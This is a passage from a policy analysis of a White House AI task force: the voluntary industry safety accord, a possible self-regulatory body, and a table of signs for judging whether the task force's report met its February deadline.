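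*CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) lists the security of open-weight models and talks with China among Nguyen's priorities. Both point to limits of the accord. The six American companies it covers have at most a moral obligation to follow it, and it does not apply to Chinese developers or to anyone who downloads an open-weight model and removes its safeguards.

Daws also reports that Clayton may let the industry create a self-regulatory organization, a body that writes safety and security standards for its own members. This would go further than the accord because a permanent organization could update its standards and check whether members follow them. It would also allow the largest developers to write standards that smaller rivals find hard to meet. The task force would have to decide who sits on the organization's board and whether the government can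 overrule it.

Supporters of the voluntary approach can point to its speed. The companies had dated commitments 65 days after they signed the accord. The Commerce Department took almost five times as long just to propose its reporting rule for large models under Biden's order.

The accord came together quickly partly because it asks less of companies than Commerce's rule, which would have required regular reports. The accord states no penalty for missing a date. Senator Chris Van Hollen's plan would mandate evaluations close to those the six companies have promised to arrange for themselves. His case for a mandate will be weaker if all six hire serious auditors and publish the results, but stronger if some give their auditors little access to their models.

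Conservatives are also divided on regulation. In *Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge*, published on the conservative site RedState, Christoph (2026) describes the problem as reining in AI without giving up the American advantage. Clayton, with nearly the opposite emphasis, promised to prevent overregulation. A report that proposed a few narrow rules might satisfy both, though it would disappoint anyone who wanted a broad law or no law at all.

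### What to look for in February

| Observation | Outcome for the task force |
| --- | --- |
| The White House publishes a report dated 12 February or earlier, covering risks, opportunities and the federal role | On time |
| An official says the task force delivered its report, but the White House releases no text | Reported done but unpublished |
| The report describes risks but makes no recommendations about the federal role | Partly done |
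| PCAST's risk report appears and the task force's does not | Unknown, or late if an official confirms that work continues |
| The task force delivers its report after 12 February | Late |
| The members amend the charter to allow more time | Late against the original date, with a note about the extension |
| Officials make no announcement | Unknown |

PCAST's report is the one most likely to be confused with the task force's. The two have similar subjects and could come out at about the same time, so a headline about "the White House's AI risk report" could refer to either. The title page should show which body wrote it. A PCAST report would be input the task force requested and would not count as the advice the task force owes the president.

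The date on the report is better evidence of whether the task force met its deadline than the date of its public release. If the White House releases a report in March with a cover date of 10 February, the task force probably met its deadline, though someone could easily have chosen the cover date afterward. A transmittal letter, or a statement made by 12 February that Trump had received the report, would be better evidence.

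If the report stays secret, later policy may reveal some of its contents. Trump could sign an executive order that cites it, or send Congress a bill that gives particular agencies new duties. Either would show that the task force had produced advice by then, but not that it had met the 120-day deadline.

If the White House published the charter before February, outsiders could see when the 120 days began, who receives the report, and whether the members promised recommendations or only an assessment. Without the charter, anyone judging the report would have to compare it with officials' descriptions of the assignment, which already differ.
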